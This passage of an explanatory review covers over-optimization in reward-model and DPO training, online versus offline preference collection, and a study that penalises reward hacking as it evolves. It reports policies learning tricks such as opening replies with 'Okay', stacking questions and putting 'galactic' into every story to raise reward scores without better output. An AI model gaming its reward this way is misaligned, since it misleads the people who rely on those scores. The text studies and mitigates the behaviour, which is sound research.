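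Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. Either way, returns diminish quickly. The theory assumes that researchers choose all the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the responses' quality, so it describes the limits of a fixed dataset. They leave comparisons chosen during training to future work.

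### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the KL constraint was loose, the models often performed best after a quarter of the data. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

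Comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the starting model gives each the same probability. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, while C never appears. DPO's loss here depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% has the same loss as the starting model, even if C is terrible. A real network won't necessarily move towards C, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

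A developer also can't easily spot the decline from the training statistics. A DPO model's accuracy at predicting the preferred response was only weakly related to how well it wrote.

### New responses and new judgments

Researchers use "online" both for training in which the policy writes new responses and for training in which people also give new judgments of those responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested only the first kind. Its offline policies learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Its online policies wrote new responses, and a preference model trained on the same comparisons judged them. Both used the same loss function.

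On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak than offline training and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Neither the offline data's narrower coverage nor its lower quality convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies didn't remove it. Offline training improved when the dataset's responses resembled those of the starting policy. A fixed set of human preference judgements can therefore be more useful if the policy is trained on its own responses, a step that InstructGPT included and DPO dropped. But the preference model still became unreliable eventually, and online policies over-optimised too.

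New judgments don't solve everything either, because raters can compare only what the policy writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a case with two possible responses, in which the starting model almost never gives the better one. They prove that online DPO can miss it for up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.02$ this is about 260 rounds, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 134,000. Their remedy is a bonus that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses. The proof concerns a worst case, so it matters most when developers want a model to do something it could hardly do before.

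*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the strongest recent result in favour of continuing to collect comparisons during training. It compares four ways of training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The offline version collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. The periodic version restarted training after every 25,600 comparisons, and the online version updated both its reward model and its policy after every 64. The fourth version also used an ensemble to estimate where the reward model was uncertain, and used those estimates to choose which responses to compare.

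The fourth version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Extrapolating, Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons. The tenfold gain isn't due to fresh answers alone, since the method included several other improvements. Earlier online algorithms had eventually collapsed despite a constant supply of new answers. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response.

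Their result suggests that the 2017 idea of requesting comparisons where reward models disagree was sound, but that the early version was too crude. However, the rater was again a program, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, which chose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. It needed no quality control, whereas the need to check human raters' work was one reason researchers had abandoned online collection.

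### Penalties that change during training

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and look for reward hacking, meaning tricks the policy has learned that raise the reward model's score without improving the response. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this for replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories, two tasks that programs can't check. They used a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters and reward models trained on human preferences.

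When trained on the reward model alone, the policy picked up several habits. About 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Many replies stacked several questions together or ended by offering the patient two options. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One habit spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

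None of these habits is harmful in a single reply, so raters judging one comparison at a time can easily miss the problem. For example, a rater who sees one reply beginning with "Okay" has no reason to object.

Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looked for suspicious patterns among the responses that training was reinforcing, and could propose one new penalty if it found the pattern under at least two prompts. A third model then checked every response for the listed patterns. The training reward became

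$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply}).$$

Each penalty was removed from the list once the policy stopped triggering it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties in total. The next table gives scores on two external benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
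| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and prevented most of the later decline. But AI judges produced these scores, and the main judge for counselling was the same model that had proposed the penalties. A different judge, Kimi K3, also scored the version with penalties higher at the end, by 4.06 to 3.54. All parts of the counselling benchmark improved, and the largest improvement was on the part that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic replies, which many of the penalties targeted.

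Baldo and colleagues then tried multi-turn training, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it could have detected repetition, but the results changed little. When they used the reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy learned some of the same tricks, including the stacked questions. The score stayed high when they added penalties.

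The researchers also added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so, each containing a response with a known trick and one without, and retrained the reward model. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly with different tricks. The researchers had built the new pairs from the penalty list and the old reward model's scores, without human judgments, and they again kept the reward model fixed while training the policy. The experiment therefore didn't test collecting fresh human comparisons during training. It shows that patching known faults once isn't enough, which is a reason to keep collecting comparisons.

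### What can replace fresh human comparisons

A KL penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but it adds no information about outputs outside that region. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold score like early stopping, since at a given KL divergence the policy was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this may depend on their settings. When the desired change is small, as in the 2019 style tasks, an initial batch of comparisons and a penalty may be enough. For larger changes, the developer has to know where to stop, and can't tell from the reward model's score because it keeps rising past that point.

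Reward-model ensembles can give a warning when their members disagree, but models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. If longer answers won almost everywhere in the data, every member may reward length, and they will agree where a warning is needed. Baldo and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles are more promising as a way to choose which comparisons to collect, though someone still has to judge them.

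AI judgments are the closest substitute for fresh human ones because AI raters can cheaply judge the policy's newest responses at every step. This addresses the problem of unfamiliar behaviour if the AI rater understands that behaviour better than the reward model does, but it doesn't correct the AI rater's own biases. None of these studies compares fresh AI judgments with fresh human ones. Only one, by Ziegler and colleagues, compares online and offline collection using human raters, and it used GPT-2.

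AI raters can probably supply most of the comparisons, but people still need to check whether training is improving the policy. This needn't be expensive, because a few hundred prompts are enough to compare the newest policy with an earlier version. A falling win rate would reveal over-optimization that the reward model's score doesn't show, though not errors that the human raters can't see.
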